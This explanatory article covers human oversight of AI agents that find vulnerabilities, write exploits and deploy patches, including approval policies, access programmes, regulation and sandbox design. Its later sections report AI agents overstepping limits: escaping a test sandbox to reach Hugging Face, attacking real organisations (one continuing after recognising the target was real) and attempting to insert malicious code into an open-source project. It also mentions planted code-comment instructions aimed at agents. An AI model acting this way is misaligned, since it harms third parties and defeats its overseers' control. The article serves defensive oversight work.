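# Human oversight of AI-written exploit code and automated patch deployment in vulnerability management

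## From finding a vulnerability to deploying its fix

Vulnerability management is the continuing work of finding, ranking, fixing and verifying security flaws in an organisation's software. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do something the software's owner did not permit, such as reading another customer's records. Scanning tools have long helped to find vulnerabilities, but people did most of the skilled work. One engineer confirmed that a reported flaw was real, and another wrote the fix. AI agents can now do both jobs. These agents are language models connected to tools that let them run commands and change files over many steps.

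Vulnerability management produces exploits and patches, both of which need particular care. An exploit is code or input that uses a vulnerability to produce an effect the owner did not permit. Security teams write exploits against their own software because a working one is strong evidence that a reported flaw is real, but attackers can use the same code. A patch is a code change meant to remove the vulnerability, and a bad one can break a service that thousands of people rely on. Human oversight here means that people keep the authority to decide when an exploit runs, who receives it, and whether a patch is merged and deployed.

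### One flaw, from discovery to fix

Suppose a company runs a web service where customers download their invoices. The service checks that a visitor has logged in, but for one type of request it never checks that the invoice belongs to that visitor's account. The faulty code comes from an open-source library that many other companies use. This company keeps its own copy of the library.

An agent reads the library's code and reports the missing check. Agents can do this on a large scale. In mid-October 2026, the AI developer OpenAI ran a chain of them on the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system used in phones, cloud servers and supercomputers. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026), one group of agents narrowed more than 40 million lines of code to the roughly 7% that was relevant to security and reachable by ordinary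 users. A second group read that part and reported 2,308 possible flaws within 12 hours.

The agent tests the claimed vulnerability by writing a proof of concept, the smallest code or input that shows a vulnerability can be triggered. For the invoice service, this is a single request from one test account for another test account's invoice. It runs against a copy of the service in a sandbox, a disposable environment from which untrusted code cannot reach other systems. Every such test needs a test oracle, the observable result that decides whether it passed. Here, the oracle is whether the first account receives the second account's invoice. In the Linux run, triage agents reproduced 1,724 of the 2,308 candidates inside isolated virtual machines in 30 hours.

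A proof of concept may fall well short of a full exploit. *FORGE* (Shaikh, 2026) grades attempts on a scale from no evidence through "triggered" and "exploited" to "compromised". In an attack on an invoice archive, for example, obtaining one stray test invoice would count as triggered, writing a script that collects a customer's invoices as exploited, and copying the whole archive as compromised. Shaikh's agents reached at least the triggered level for 409 of 603 known vulnerabilities, at $1.50 each. The agents attacked small applications that the system had built around the vulnerable packages so that exploitation could succeed, so this result is weak evidence of how they would perform against a real service with other defences in front of it.

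Ranking comes next, because most organisations have more flaws than they can fix at once. Czarniak (2026), in *Demystifying AI Exploits*, a guide from the security firm Mandiant, gives a sample formula with weights that each organisation can change:

score = 0.20 × severity + 0.40 × asset + 0.40 × threat

Each part runs from 0 to 100. Severity is the flaw's Common Vulnerability Scoring System rating, which runs from 0 to 10, multiplied by ten. The asset score reaches 100 for an internet-facing system that holds customer data. The threat score is 25 for a theoretical and highly complex exploit, 75 once a proof of concept exists, and 100 when relevant attackers are already using the flaw. If the invoice flaw has a severity rating of 6.5, its total score is 13 + 40 + 30 = 83. With a threat score of 25, the total would be 63, so the proof of concept adds 20 points. Ratings alone can be a poor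 guide to which flaws an agent can trigger. In Shaikh's tests, the success rate stayed near 68% whether a flaw's severity rating or its predicted likelihood of exploitation was high or low.

The agent then writes a patch that adds the missing ownership check and submits it as a pull request, a proposed code change that is checked and reviewed before being merged into the main code. Automated tests run on the proposal, including some for regressions, which are faults that a change introduces into behaviour that worked before. Czarniak also recommends rerunning the original proof of concept against the patched code, where it should now fail.

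A bad patch can pass both kinds of test. Suppose some of the service's users are accountants who download invoices for several client companies. A strict ownership check would lock them out. If nobody wrote a test for accountants, the test results won't show the problem, but a person who knows the business might notice it.

Merging adds the proposed change to the main code, and deployment puts the merged code into service on production systems, the ones customers use. A careful company makes a staged release, deploying to a small share of systems first and widening the release only if measurements stay normal. It also keeps an audit log, a protected record of who or what took each action, when, and on whose authority. Because other companies use the same library, it reports the flaw to the library's maintainers too. The usual method is coordinated disclosure, which means reporting the flaw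 privately and publishing it after an agreed or stated delay.

An agent with the right credentials could merge and deploy a patch by itself, but some current products and programmes leave that decision to people. In Claude Security, a code-scanning product, a person must review and approve every patch before anyone implements it, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a programme for open-source projects in which maintainers decide which patches to deploy and how to handle disclosure.

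### The four actions that matter for oversight

Reading code and drafting a patch change nothing outside the agent's own workspace. Running the exploit, sharing it, merging the patch and deploying it can all affect other people, and mistakes at some of these steps are much harder to reverse than at others.

| Action | What a wrong approval could do in the invoice case | Can the company undo it? |
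|---|---|---|
| Running the exploit | The code reaches the live service instead of the sandbox and copies or damages real invoices. | Backups can restore damaged records. Nothing can take back a disclosure. |
| Sharing the exploit | A recipient leaks it or uses it against other companies that have the same library. | No. The company can only help others to patch sooner. |
| Merging the patch | The main code gains a faulty fix or a new flaw, and later versions inherit it. In a public project, the change also shows readers where the old flaw was. | Usually, by a further change before deployment. The publicity stays. |
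| Deploying the patch | Accountants lose access, or the service stops, or the flaw stays open while the company believes it has closed it. | The company can return to the old code, which reopens the flaw. Altered data and lost business may not come back. |

A wrong refusal also does harm. Refusing to run an exploit may leave a real flaw in the backlog as an unproven report, and refusing to deploy a correct patch leaves customers exposed. A manager can reverse the refusal the next morning, but that won't undo an attack that happened overnight.

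The boundaries between the actions also depend on how a company has set up its systems. Some organisations deploy every merged change automatically, so the decision to merge is also the decision to deploy, and a reviewer would be wrong to treat the merge as the easily reversible step.

### Approvals, notifications and the loop

An approval gate is a point where the process stops until an authorised person accepts or rejects the next action. This puts a human in the loop. With a human on the loop, the system instead acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it.

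A notification and a request for approval differ in what happens if the person does nothing. Suppose the invoice company's agent posts a message that it will deploy the patch in ten minutes unless someone objects, and the engineer on duty is asleep. The patch goes live, so the message was a notification and the engineer was on the loop at best. If the agent had requested approval, the patch would still be waiting in the morning. A message that arrives after deployment gives the engineer even less control, since they can then only repair the result.

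Neither arrangement is right for every action. Having a person on the loop works well for actions that someone can stop in time or easily reverse, such as the first small stage of a staged release. It works poorly for sharing an exploit, because the recipient already has the code by the time anyone objects.

### From scanners to agents

Automated security tools are much older than language models. Scanners use fixed methods to parse the structure of the code or monitor the program as it runs. Fuzzing feeds a program large numbers of generated inputs and checks for crashes. These tools produce findings, and people traditionally handled the remaining steps, up to deploying the fix.

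DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, held the Cyber Grand Challenge from 2014 to 2016. *ATLANTIS* (2025) credits it with the first fully autonomous systems that detected, exploited and patched flaws. These systems worked on simplified programs in a controlled testbed. They relied mainly on fuzzing and on symbolic execution, which determines what inputs will lead a program down a given path. *Rise of the HaCRS* (2017) reports that they exploited only 20 of the 87 vulnerable programs.

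DARPA's next contest, the AI Cyber Challenge of 2023 to 2025, added language models and moved to real open-source software. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied the final, in which seven teams' systems ran for around 143 hours with no human help. Five teams used language models to find flaws directly and combined this with fuzzing, so that each method supplied the other with inputs to try. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems found 54 of 63 planted flaws, patched 43 of them, and also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. They submitted patches in 45 minutes on average, and the average cost per task was about $152.

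The contest's scoring rules rewarded both speed and accuracy. According to Zhang and colleagues, a last-minute submission earned half the points of an immediate one, while a system whose submissions were right only half the time lost just 6% of its total for that challenge. Wrongly linking a patch to a finding carried a separate penalty. Those weights may suit a contest, where a bad patch doesn't break software that people use, but a company with paying customers would probably want to penalize errors more heavily.

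AI models then became much better at writing exploits. In spring 2026, Anthropic gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, a set of already patched flaws in the Firefox browser. The model developed working exploits 181 times. The company's earlier model, Opus 4.6, had done so twice in several hundred attempts.

By November 2026, the public state of the art was Claude Mythos 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber. Claude Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026), though some of these may have been in its training data. GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit a specified flaw in a remote target, and its predecessor scored 32.1% (Help Net Security, *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed*, 2026).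 Both developers limit direct access to organisations they have approved.

The Linux run linked the stages together. Agents reproduced the candidate flaws, then wrote exploits for 948 distinct vulnerabilities, along with a patch for every one. The exploits each gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* puts the model fees at $1.2 million. Security researchers review every exploit, patch and proposed severity rating before anything goes to the kernel's maintainers.

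### Errors caught and time lost

Review catches errors but delays the fix, leaving the vulnerability open longer. Most disagreements about oversight in this field stem from this tradeoff.

In an early Linux run, the agents claimed 200 successful exploits, but human reviewers found that 20 of them used a different flaw from the one assigned. A patch for the assigned flaw would have left the other flaw exploitable. Errors also spread when nobody checks before publishing. After the developers of PHP, a programming language for websites, fixed two flaws in October 2026, hundreds of non-working proofs of concept appeared online. The security community had to check each one, as Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) recounts.

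Waiting to deploy a patch has become more dangerous, according to the same article. Google's analysts found an attacker's server with agents that turned newly released patches into working attacks and launched them without human involvement. Anyone slow to deploy a published patch is exposed to such attacks, and attackers often strike before a patch exists. Keeping a flaw private while it waits for review may not help much either. When OpenAI finished its scan and manual analysis of the Linux findings after ten days, 299 of the 948 flaws were already being publicly reported and discussed, which suggests that other people were finding many of the same ones. ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* reports that OpenAI calls automated patch generation "essential" for limiting the exploitation window. That supports writing patches faster, but it does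 not by itself show that people should stop reviewing them.

A hypothetical timetable for the invoice flaw shows how waiting for review can delay a fix. The agent reports the missing check at 9:00 on Monday, and by 13:00 it has run the exploit, written the patch and passed the tests. The reviewer opens the pull request at 10:00 on Wednesday, notices that the patch would lock out the accountants, corrects it and merges it at 11:00. Deployment runs from 9:00 to 13:00 on Thursday. The flaw stays open for 76 hours after its discovery, and the reviewer works on it for one of them. Skipping the review would have saved 46 hours but deployed the faulty patch. Starting the review at 13:00 on Monday would have saved 45 hours and still caught the mistake.

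The difficulty, though, is finding reviewers with enough time. At an hour per patch, one person would need nearly 24 working weeks to review the 948 patches from the Linux run.

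## Deciding which steps need a person's approval

When agents write patches faster than engineers can read them, a company has to choose which steps need a person's approval. It records those choices in an approval policy. To write the policy, it lists the actions its agents can take, rates each by impact and reversibility, and assigns a level of approval to each rating.

### Rating the actions

Each entry on the list should be narrow enough that its consequences don't vary much. "Running the exploit" is too broad, because a run in the sandbox can damage only a disposable copy, while a run against the live service can expose real invoices. The invoice company would list these two steps separately, and would do the same for sharing an exploit inside the company and sharing it outside.

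Impact is the harm that a mistake could plausibly do, even if most such actions turn out fine. In this example, impact is low if the harm stays inside the agent's workspace, medium if it reaches colleagues or a small share of customers, and high if it reaches many customers, other companies or the main code that every later version is built from. An action counts as reversible only if the company can undo it quickly and completely. Restoring backups over two days is too slow, and returning to the old code does not undo a leak of customers' data.

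There are four levels of approval. An automatic action goes ahead and leaves an entry in the audit log. At the "notify" level the action also goes ahead, but a named person receives a message and can stop or reverse it. The other two levels are approval gates with one approver or two. A short rule connects the ratings to the levels:

- Low impact: automatic.
- Medium impact: notify if the action is reversible, one approver if it isn't.
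- High impact: one approver if the action is reversible, two approvers if it isn't.

For the invoice company, the rule produces this policy:

| Action | Case | Impact | Reversible? | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running the exploit | In the sandbox, against a copy of the service with made-up data | Low | Yes | Automatic |
| Running the exploit | Against the live service | High | No | Two approvers |
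| Sharing the exploit | With another team in the company | Medium | No | One approver |
| Sharing the exploit | With anyone outside the company | High | No | Two approvers |
| Merging the patch | Into private code, with deployment as a separate step | High | Yes | One approver |
| Merging the patch | Into a public project, where the change reveals the flaw | High | No | Two approvers |
| Deploying the patch | To 1% of systems, with an automatic return to the old code | Medium | Yes | Notify |
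| Deploying the patch | To all systems | High | Yes | One approver |
| Deploying the patch | To any system, if the patch alters stored data | High | No | Two approvers |

People still approve the automatic actions, but they do it in advance and for a whole class of actions. Someone with authority over the sandbox agrees that any exploit the agent writes for this service may run there. Preferably, the approval expires on a fixed date, so that someone has to review it.

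The ratings are judgements, and the 1% row is the easiest to dispute. It is based on a bad patch causing an outage or locking people out, which the company could fix by restoring the old code. But the invoice patch changes the code that decides who can see which invoice. A mistake there could expose invoices even on 1% of systems, and the company couldn't undo that. The policy therefore needs another rule based on which code a patch changes. For example, any patch to login, permissions, payments or encryption could move up one level. The invoice patch would then need two approvers to merge and one for the first stage of deployment.

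A second approver adds little delay if both people receive the request at the same time, and is most useful when the two know different things. An engineer might confirm that the ownership check works, while someone from customer support would remember that it also affects the accountants.

The policy must also cover cases the table leaves out. If merging a change deploys it automatically, the merge needs the stricter of the approvals required for merging and deploying. An unlisted action should wait for one approver. Since an unanswered request leaves the flaw open, the policy should name a deputy and state how long a request can wait before it goes to that person.

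### The Five Eyes guidance

On 1 May 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) announced joint guidance on AI agents from six agencies in the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, covers agents of every kind, including ones that handle procurement or customer support. Security teams have to work out for themselves how it applies to exploits and patches.

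The agencies recommend that agents take no high-impact action without a person's prior approval. They want approval checkpoints wherever an error would have serious consequences, such as system resets, deletion of critical records and network egress (connections from the agent's environment to the outside). Egress matters for exploit testing because an agent in a sandbox may ask for an outside connection just to download a missing software package. Under this advice, the agent should wait for a person to approve that connection.

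The agencies recommend that organisations decide which actions need safeguards by rating each one's impact, reversibility and likelihood of harm. The invoice company's rule leaves out likelihood because the company has no record of how often a newly installed agent makes mistakes. Once the company has that record, it can use the data to relax some approval requirements.

The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when approval is required. An agent that rates its own actions could describe a rewritten permission check as a minor cleanup and skip approval, either by mistake or because someone planted misleading instructions in the code it was reading. Approval rules are safer when they depend on facts the agent can't reword, such as which files the patch changes, which machine the exploit will run on and who will receive it. The agencies also say that agents should not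 be able to change their own privileges, and should stop and refer the matter to a person when uncertain.

The guidance suggests having several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and having a person approve high-stakes actions as well. This requires less human approval than the invoice company's policy, which sometimes requires two people to approve. If the agents all run on the same model, their agreement is probably weaker evidence than it looks, since they may miss the same problems.

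The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. This advice is best read as a starting point, although a strict reading would rule out letting an agent deploy anything to a production system. In the same document, the agencies explain how to require human approval for high-impact actions, which would be unnecessary if agents never took such actions. They recommend starting with clearly defined low-risk tasks and increasing an agent's access and independence in phases, with continuous evaluation to decide when to expand or reduce them. A security team might first let the agent read code and draft patches, then run exploits in the sandbox, and only much later start the first stage of a deployment by itself.

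Statistics can help a company decide how many patches an agent must produce without faults before the company relaxes an approval requirement. Suppose reviewers have checked 50 of the agent's patches and found no faults. A common rule of thumb is to divide three by the number of patches checked, which gives the highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence. In this case the rate is 3/50, so about 6% of patches could still be bad. Lowering that figure to 1% would take 300 clean patches. This estimate assumes that the reviewers would have noticed any faults and that future patches will resemble past ones. A new model version undermines the second assumption, so the company should restart the count after an upgrade.

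Australia's Digital Transformation Agency puts less weight on prior approval than the Five Eyes guidance does. Its standard for government use of agents gives a human on the loop as an example of suitable oversight, though it also calls for clearly defined decision points and approvals. The two documents are compatible if people approve high-impact actions and only monitor the rest. Neither shows how much approvals help. The Five Eyes agencies support their advice with illustrative scenarios and don't measure how often an approval prevents harm or how much delay it causes.

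### What the risk score can decide

It is tempting to set approvals by the risk score that a company already uses to rank its vulnerabilities. Take a flaw with a severity rating of 9.8 and a public proof of concept. On an internet-facing system that holds customer data, the sample formula from Czarniak gives it this score:

0.20 × 98 + 0.40 × 100 + 0.40 × 75 = 19.6 + 40 + 30 = 89.6

An internal system with no sensitive data has an asset score of 25, so the same flaw there scores:

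0.20 × 98 + 0.40 × 25 + 0.40 × 75 = 19.6 + 10 + 30 = 59.6

The 30-point difference comes entirely from where the flaw is. That is sensible for deciding what to fix first, though some of the weights are debatable. If relevant attackers start exploiting the flaw, its score on the internal system rises to 69.6, the same score it gets on the customer-facing system when the exploit is only theoretical and highly complex. A company that would rather deal with the active attack first needs different weights.

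The threat score also gives the 75 points for a proof of concept to any flaw of a type that AI agents can easily exploit, so writing a proof of concept for such a flaw doesn't change its score. The company may still want one to confirm that the flaw is real, but it doesn't need one to justify treating the flaw as urgent.

The score can't be used to decide how much review a change needs, because none of its three inputs describes the patch. The 9.8 flaw scores 89.6 whether its fix adds a single line or replaces the whole login system. A change can also be dangerous when the score is low. Suppose the flaw is in an internal server that assigns network addresses to every computer in the office. The server holds no sensitive data, so the flaw scores 59.6, but a bad patch could take the entire office offline.

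Basing the number of approvers on the score would cause problems whether higher scores required more approvers or fewer. Requiring more would delay the most urgent patches longest, while requiring fewer would mean the least checking for patches to exposed systems that hold a lot of customer data.

The score is better used to set deadlines. Czarniak recommends that it influence how quickly a team must fix a flaw, unless an outside requirement takes priority. It could also set how soon a reviewer must start. The invoice company could require review to begin within an hour for scores above 80, and on the next working day for scores between 50 and 80. The invoice flaw scored 83, so its patch would have waited at most an hour for a reviewer instead of 45. However, the company would have to pay for someone to be available, and the deadline would help little if [reviewers already had more requests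 than they could read](#).

### Who may ask for exploit code

Before an engineer asks a model to write an exploit, the company needs permission from whoever owns the target system and, for the most capable models, from the model's developer.

The owner's permission should be in writing, from someone with authority over the system. Testing without it can be a crime under laws such as the UK's Computer Misuse Act, even if the tester means well. The document should state the target scope (the systems, software versions and accounts the test may touch), the dates, the permitted effects and a person to call if something goes wrong. For the invoice flaw, the scope might be one version of the service, running in the sandbox with two test accounts, for 14 days. It would exclude the live service. It could not include other companies' services, because having a copy of the same library doesn't give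 anyone the right to test someone else's installation of it.

Many cloud and model providers block or slow down automated attack testing by default, Czarniak notes, so a team may need a testing agreement with them as well. According to Digital Watch's *UK's NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to consider several issues before using AI to look for vulnerabilities, including the model's permissions, its access to production, data retention and the countries whose laws apply to a hosted model.

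Model developers run vetted-access programmes because a request for exploit code looks much the same whether it comes from a defender or an attacker. OpenAI's programme is Trusted Access for Cyber, which it now also calls Daybreak Access. Anthropic's is the Cyber Verification Program. Both have tiers, and both restrict the exploit development tier to organisations.

| Programme | Tier | Relevant work | Who can apply |
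|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Daybreak Blue | Vulnerability triage, code review, patch validation | Individuals and organisations |
| OpenAI | Daybreak Red | Exploit development and validation, authorised attack testing | Organisations |
| Anthropic | Defense Access | Vulnerability triage and validation | Individuals and organisations |
| Anthropic | Red Team Access | Exploit development, authorised attack testing | Organisations, up to 75 users |
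| Anthropic | Specialized Access | Authorised attack testing of critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques | Organisations, up to 25 users |

The access tier needed for a simple proof of concept may depend on the provider. OpenAI places proof-of-concept exploit development in Daybreak Red. Anthropic's lower tier includes validating vulnerabilities, so it might allow the invoice company's single test request, but a full exploit would need Red Team Access.

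An access tier can make a large difference to which requests a model completes. The Stack's *OpenAI rolls out new access levels for members of its AI security club* reports figures that OpenAI published in August 2026 for requests involving advanced attack work, such as linking several exploits together. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which only Daybreak Red members can use, completed 95.0% of them. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5%, and Daybreak Blue access raised that only to 2.0%. Some of the gap between the two models probably reflects the cyber model's special training, so the figures don't isolate the effect of approval.

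Applicants for the higher tiers must show that they can control the access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) requires Red Team applicants to have phishing-resistant login, company-controlled devices, limits on outbound network connections and background checks. An in-house team must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems authorises each test in advance. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will also require phishing-resistant login and will no longer accept long-lived API keys, the credentials that programs use to reach the model.

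Teams should apply for Red Team access before they need it. Anthropic aims to decide applications within two weeks but says reviews are currently taking longer. Teams can also lose access after approval if their organisation exceeds its user limit, which suspends the programme in all of its workspaces. Every administrator in Anthropic's developer console counts towards that limit, so a company that adds several people during an incident could cut off its own testers.

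A developer's approval establishes who the customer is and what kind of work it does, but doesn't authorise a particular test. OpenAI limits Daybreak to systems that the customer owns, operates or has explicit authorisation to test, and the customer is responsible for staying within that scope. OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes both cover a company's internal work by default. A testing firm that wants to use Claude for its clients needs separate approval from Anthropic for each service.

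Inside the company, access should be narrower still. Daybreak is off by default, and an administrator turns it on for particular users or projects. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* tells organisations to name, before they begin, who will run the first workflow and who will review it, and to keep humans in the loop for high-impact findings and fixes. The invoice company might give access to three security engineers and let everyone else send requests to them.

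### Which rules are binding

A company can depart from the Five Eyes guidance because it is advice, but the access programmes are contracts. Under OpenAI's terms for organisations in Trusted Access for Cyber, the customer is responsible for everything done with its approved credentials. If misuse of those credentials leads to a claim by a third party, the customer must cover OpenAI's costs, and the usual limits on its liability don't apply. Government customers don't have to cover these costs where the law forbids them to agree to do so. OpenAI can also suspend access at its discretion, so a company that depends on one model for urgent testing needs another way to do the work.

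Change-control rules apply most directly to patches. The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) applies to organisations that handle payment card data, usually through their contracts with banks and card companies. For changes to the production systems it covers, it requires documented approval by authorised parties, testing, and a way to recover if the change fails. An invoice service that stores no card data may still fall under the standard if it connects to systems that do.

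PCI DSS doesn't prescribe the four levels of approval used here, and a company could meet it with one approver or two. The automatic and notify levels are the difficult cases. A company that wants to deploy a patch to production under a general approval given in advance should ask its PCI assessor whether that counts as documented approval. Czarniak advises keeping a permanent record of the test results, the model version that proposed the fix and the engineer who approved the merge.

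Other rules push towards speed. CISA's binding directives can set deadlines for US federal civilian agencies to fix vulnerabilities, and an agency can't extend a deadline just because its reviewers are busy.

The EU AI Act requires human oversight only for systems it classes as high-risk, and that requirement doesn't apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed it. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the high-risk requirements apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in the sensitive areas listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, credit, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts.

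Most vulnerability-management agents will probably never fall under this duty. Finding and patching flaws in an invoice service isn't one of the listed uses. The closest category is critical infrastructure, but it covers AI that acts as a safety component, for example in running an electricity or water supply. Under recital 55 of the original Act, components intended solely for cybersecurity don't count as safety components. Recitals guide how a law is interpreted but don't create rules, so some uncertainty remains. An agent that patched a power company's control software and also helped to operate the grid would be harder to exclude, because cybersecurity wouldn't be its only purpose.

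Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that organisations that use AI systems must already take measures to support AI literacy among the staff who operate them. For an invoice company covered by the Act, this could mean training its approvers in how agents make mistakes, but the duty doesn't require anyone to approve a patch.

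## Isolating AI-written exploit code while it runs

The invoice company's policy lets the agent run exploits in the sandbox without asking each time. That is safe only if the sandbox contains them, and exploit code is much harder to contain than ordinary test code. Unlike an ordinary test, an exploit does damage when it works, and it may gain more control over the machine than the testers meant to give it.

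The agent that writes the exploit is also hard to predict. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) set agents a security challenge on a simulated network and gave them internet access to download tools. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the 122 runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project, but a human maintainer rejected it. In some runs, a faulty prompt had made the challenge look impossible by permitted means, but agents also overstepped in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

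Czarniak advises teams to treat the code they are testing as untrusted input, because its comments may contain hidden instructions for an AI agent, such as to ignore a flaw or send out the machine's settings. The invoice company's library is open source, so strangers may have written some of the comments that the company's agent reads.

### Building the sandbox

AISI distinguishes controls on the agent's tools, on its access to the host machine and on its access to the network. A strong control in one area doesn't make up for a weak one in another. In AISI's July test, no agent tried to break out of the virtual machines, but agents took unsanctioned actions over the open internet connection.

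Each task gets a new machine, built from a fixed template. Before each attempt, the system restores the copy of the invoice service to its starting state, so damage from one attempt can't affect the next. Tasks should not share storage that agents can write to. One agent in AISI's test left accounts and instructions on a public website, and later agents found and used them.

The machine can be a container or a virtual machine. Containers on the same host share its kernel, which makes them quick to start and light enough to run in large numbers. A virtual machine has its own kernel and runs on simulated hardware. The difference matters most when an exploit attacks the kernel, as the 948 exploits in OpenAI's Linux run did. Such an exploit could escape a container and take over the host and every other container on it, but in a virtual machine it would control only that machine unless it also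 broke through the software that separates the machine from its host.

Czarniak recommends isolated containers without special privileges, while OpenAI now requires virtual machines for any high-risk or untrusted code that its models write. A virtual machine for each task is the better choice because the sandbox has to contain everything the agent writes, including its failed attempts. A container would probably be enough for the invoice exploit itself, which is a single web request that doesn't attack the kernel. The service's own containers can run inside the virtual machine.

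The firewall should block every connection by default, and the operator should allow only those the test needs. The invoice flaw test needs only one, from the agent's machine to the copy of the service. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommended this approach in interim advice in August 2026. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* describes the NCSC's four-level scale for network restrictions, which runs from open access to no outside network at all. If the invoice company installs the tools in the template beforehand, it can avoid opening internet access for the reason AISI did. It should also check what each permitted service can reach, because a shared file store with its own internet connection could give the sandbox an indirect route out.

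A hosted model makes isolation harder because the agent has to exchange messages with the model's provider. At the top of the NCSC's scale, the organisation runs the model locally. Otherwise, Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the agency advises separating the place where the agent acts from the service that runs the model. The invoice company can do this with a controller, an ordinary program on another machine that passes the agent's commands into the sandbox and returns the results to the model. The sandbox then needs no connection to the provider. The controller must never run the results as commands, because they may contain planted instructions.

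The copy of the service holds only made-up customers and invoices. Czarniak advises using only synthetic data outside production, and a real customer database with the names removed would not meet that standard. No production password, key or login session should enter the sandbox, even if the agent has no reason to use it. The credentials for the agent's test accounts should work only in the sandbox and expire when the job ends. The controller can add them to the agent's requests in transit, so that the agent never sees them.

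### Placing the limits outside the agent's reach

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could carry out cyberattacks with their usual safeguards switched off. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) reported that the models acted beyond their intended test environment and accessed the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that AI researchers use to share models and data.

According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox before the incident. The company's new design allows for the possibility that any one barrier may fail. High-risk code now runs behind two separate network controls, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding infrastructure, and OpenAI has added controls to stop a workload from changing its own network boundaries.

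The invoice company can apply the same principle by making sure that nothing inside the sandbox can change its limits. The controller should keep the time, because an exploit that takes over the agent's machine can also stop a timer running there. The firewall rules belong on a separate system whose password never enters the sandbox, and the spending cap belongs in the company's account with the model provider. The controller should also write the logs. In the Five Eyes guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that agents have no write access to logs.

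The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, recommends network filters, rate limits and a list of forbidden destructive commands that the agent can't bypass. The command list is probably the weakest of these for exploit testing, because a program can often produce the same effect without using a forbidden command.

Written instructions reduce the risk but can't replace these barriers. After the July incident, OpenAI found that its standard product software and instructions cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. A company that makes thousands of runs still has to contain the rare failure.

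The instructions given to the model also have to be accurate. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which the prompt wrongly stated that Claude models had no internet access. The models broke into the systems of three real organisations, mostly believing that these were part of the exercise. Anthropic thinks the models probably wouldn't have gone online if the prompt had explained which systems were in scope. Even so, one model kept attacking in all four of its runs after it recognised that the target was real.

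### Ending a run

An agent that fails can keep rewriting its exploit for as long as someone pays for it. Czarniak recommends limiting the time and the number of attempts so that money isn't wasted this way. These limits also make the test safer. In the July evaluation, some of OpenAI's agents took increasingly risky approaches as they put more effort into their tasks. The company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed through unauthorised channels.

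An agent given a false vulnerability report is in a similar position, since there is nothing for it to exploit. It therefore needs a permitted way to give up, such as reporting that it could not confirm the flaw.

The operator also needs a stop control. The NCSC advises that organisations should always be able to halt an agent immediately, and that this may mean cutting its network access and its connection to the model as well as ending its process. The invoice company's stop control should do all three and then freeze the machine so that investigators can examine it.

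A stop control is of little use until someone notices the problem. AISI ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of its security alert on 28 July, but the unsanctioned actions had begun on 25 July. Anthropic did not find its earliest incident, from April, until July. After these incidents, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called for real-time oversight and warned against relying on detection after the fact. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alerts are false.

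The invoice company can be stricter because stopping a sandbox test delays testing by only a few minutes. If the agent tries to make a forbidden connection, the controller stops the run immediately and a person decides whether to restart it. Some stops will have innocent causes, such as a missing software package.

When a run ends normally, the controller copies out the log and the proof of concept, then deletes the machine, its disks and its saved states, and cancels its credentials. Moving the exploit anywhere else needs a separate decision.

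### What the operator approves

Before the first run, an operator approves the target, its version, the permitted effect and the duration. The OWASP foundation, which publishes software security standards, has drafted one for software that carries out authorised attack tests by itself. Of its 173 requirements, 26 concern the boundaries of the test. The first mandatory one in the April 2026 version is that the rules of engagement, the written terms of the test, be specified and validated.

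For the invoice flaw, a completed run request could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Can one customer download another customer's invoice? |
| Target | The copy of the invoice service in the sandbox |
| Version | Release 8.2 with the company's current copy of the library, and any patched build that the agent makes from it |
| Permitted effect | While logged in as test account A, read made-up invoices that belong to test account B |
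| Forbidden effects | Changing or deleting records, stopping the service, connecting to anything except the target |
| Data | Two test accounts and 40 made-up invoices |
| Duration | Monday, 9:30 to 13:00, with at most 5 minutes for each run |
| Other limits | 20 runs and $20 in model fees |
| Agent | The model version and sandbox template that passed this morning's checks |
| Stop control | The engineer on duty. The controller also stops the run at the first forbidden connection |
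| Afterwards | Keep the log and the proof of concept in restricted storage. Delete everything else |
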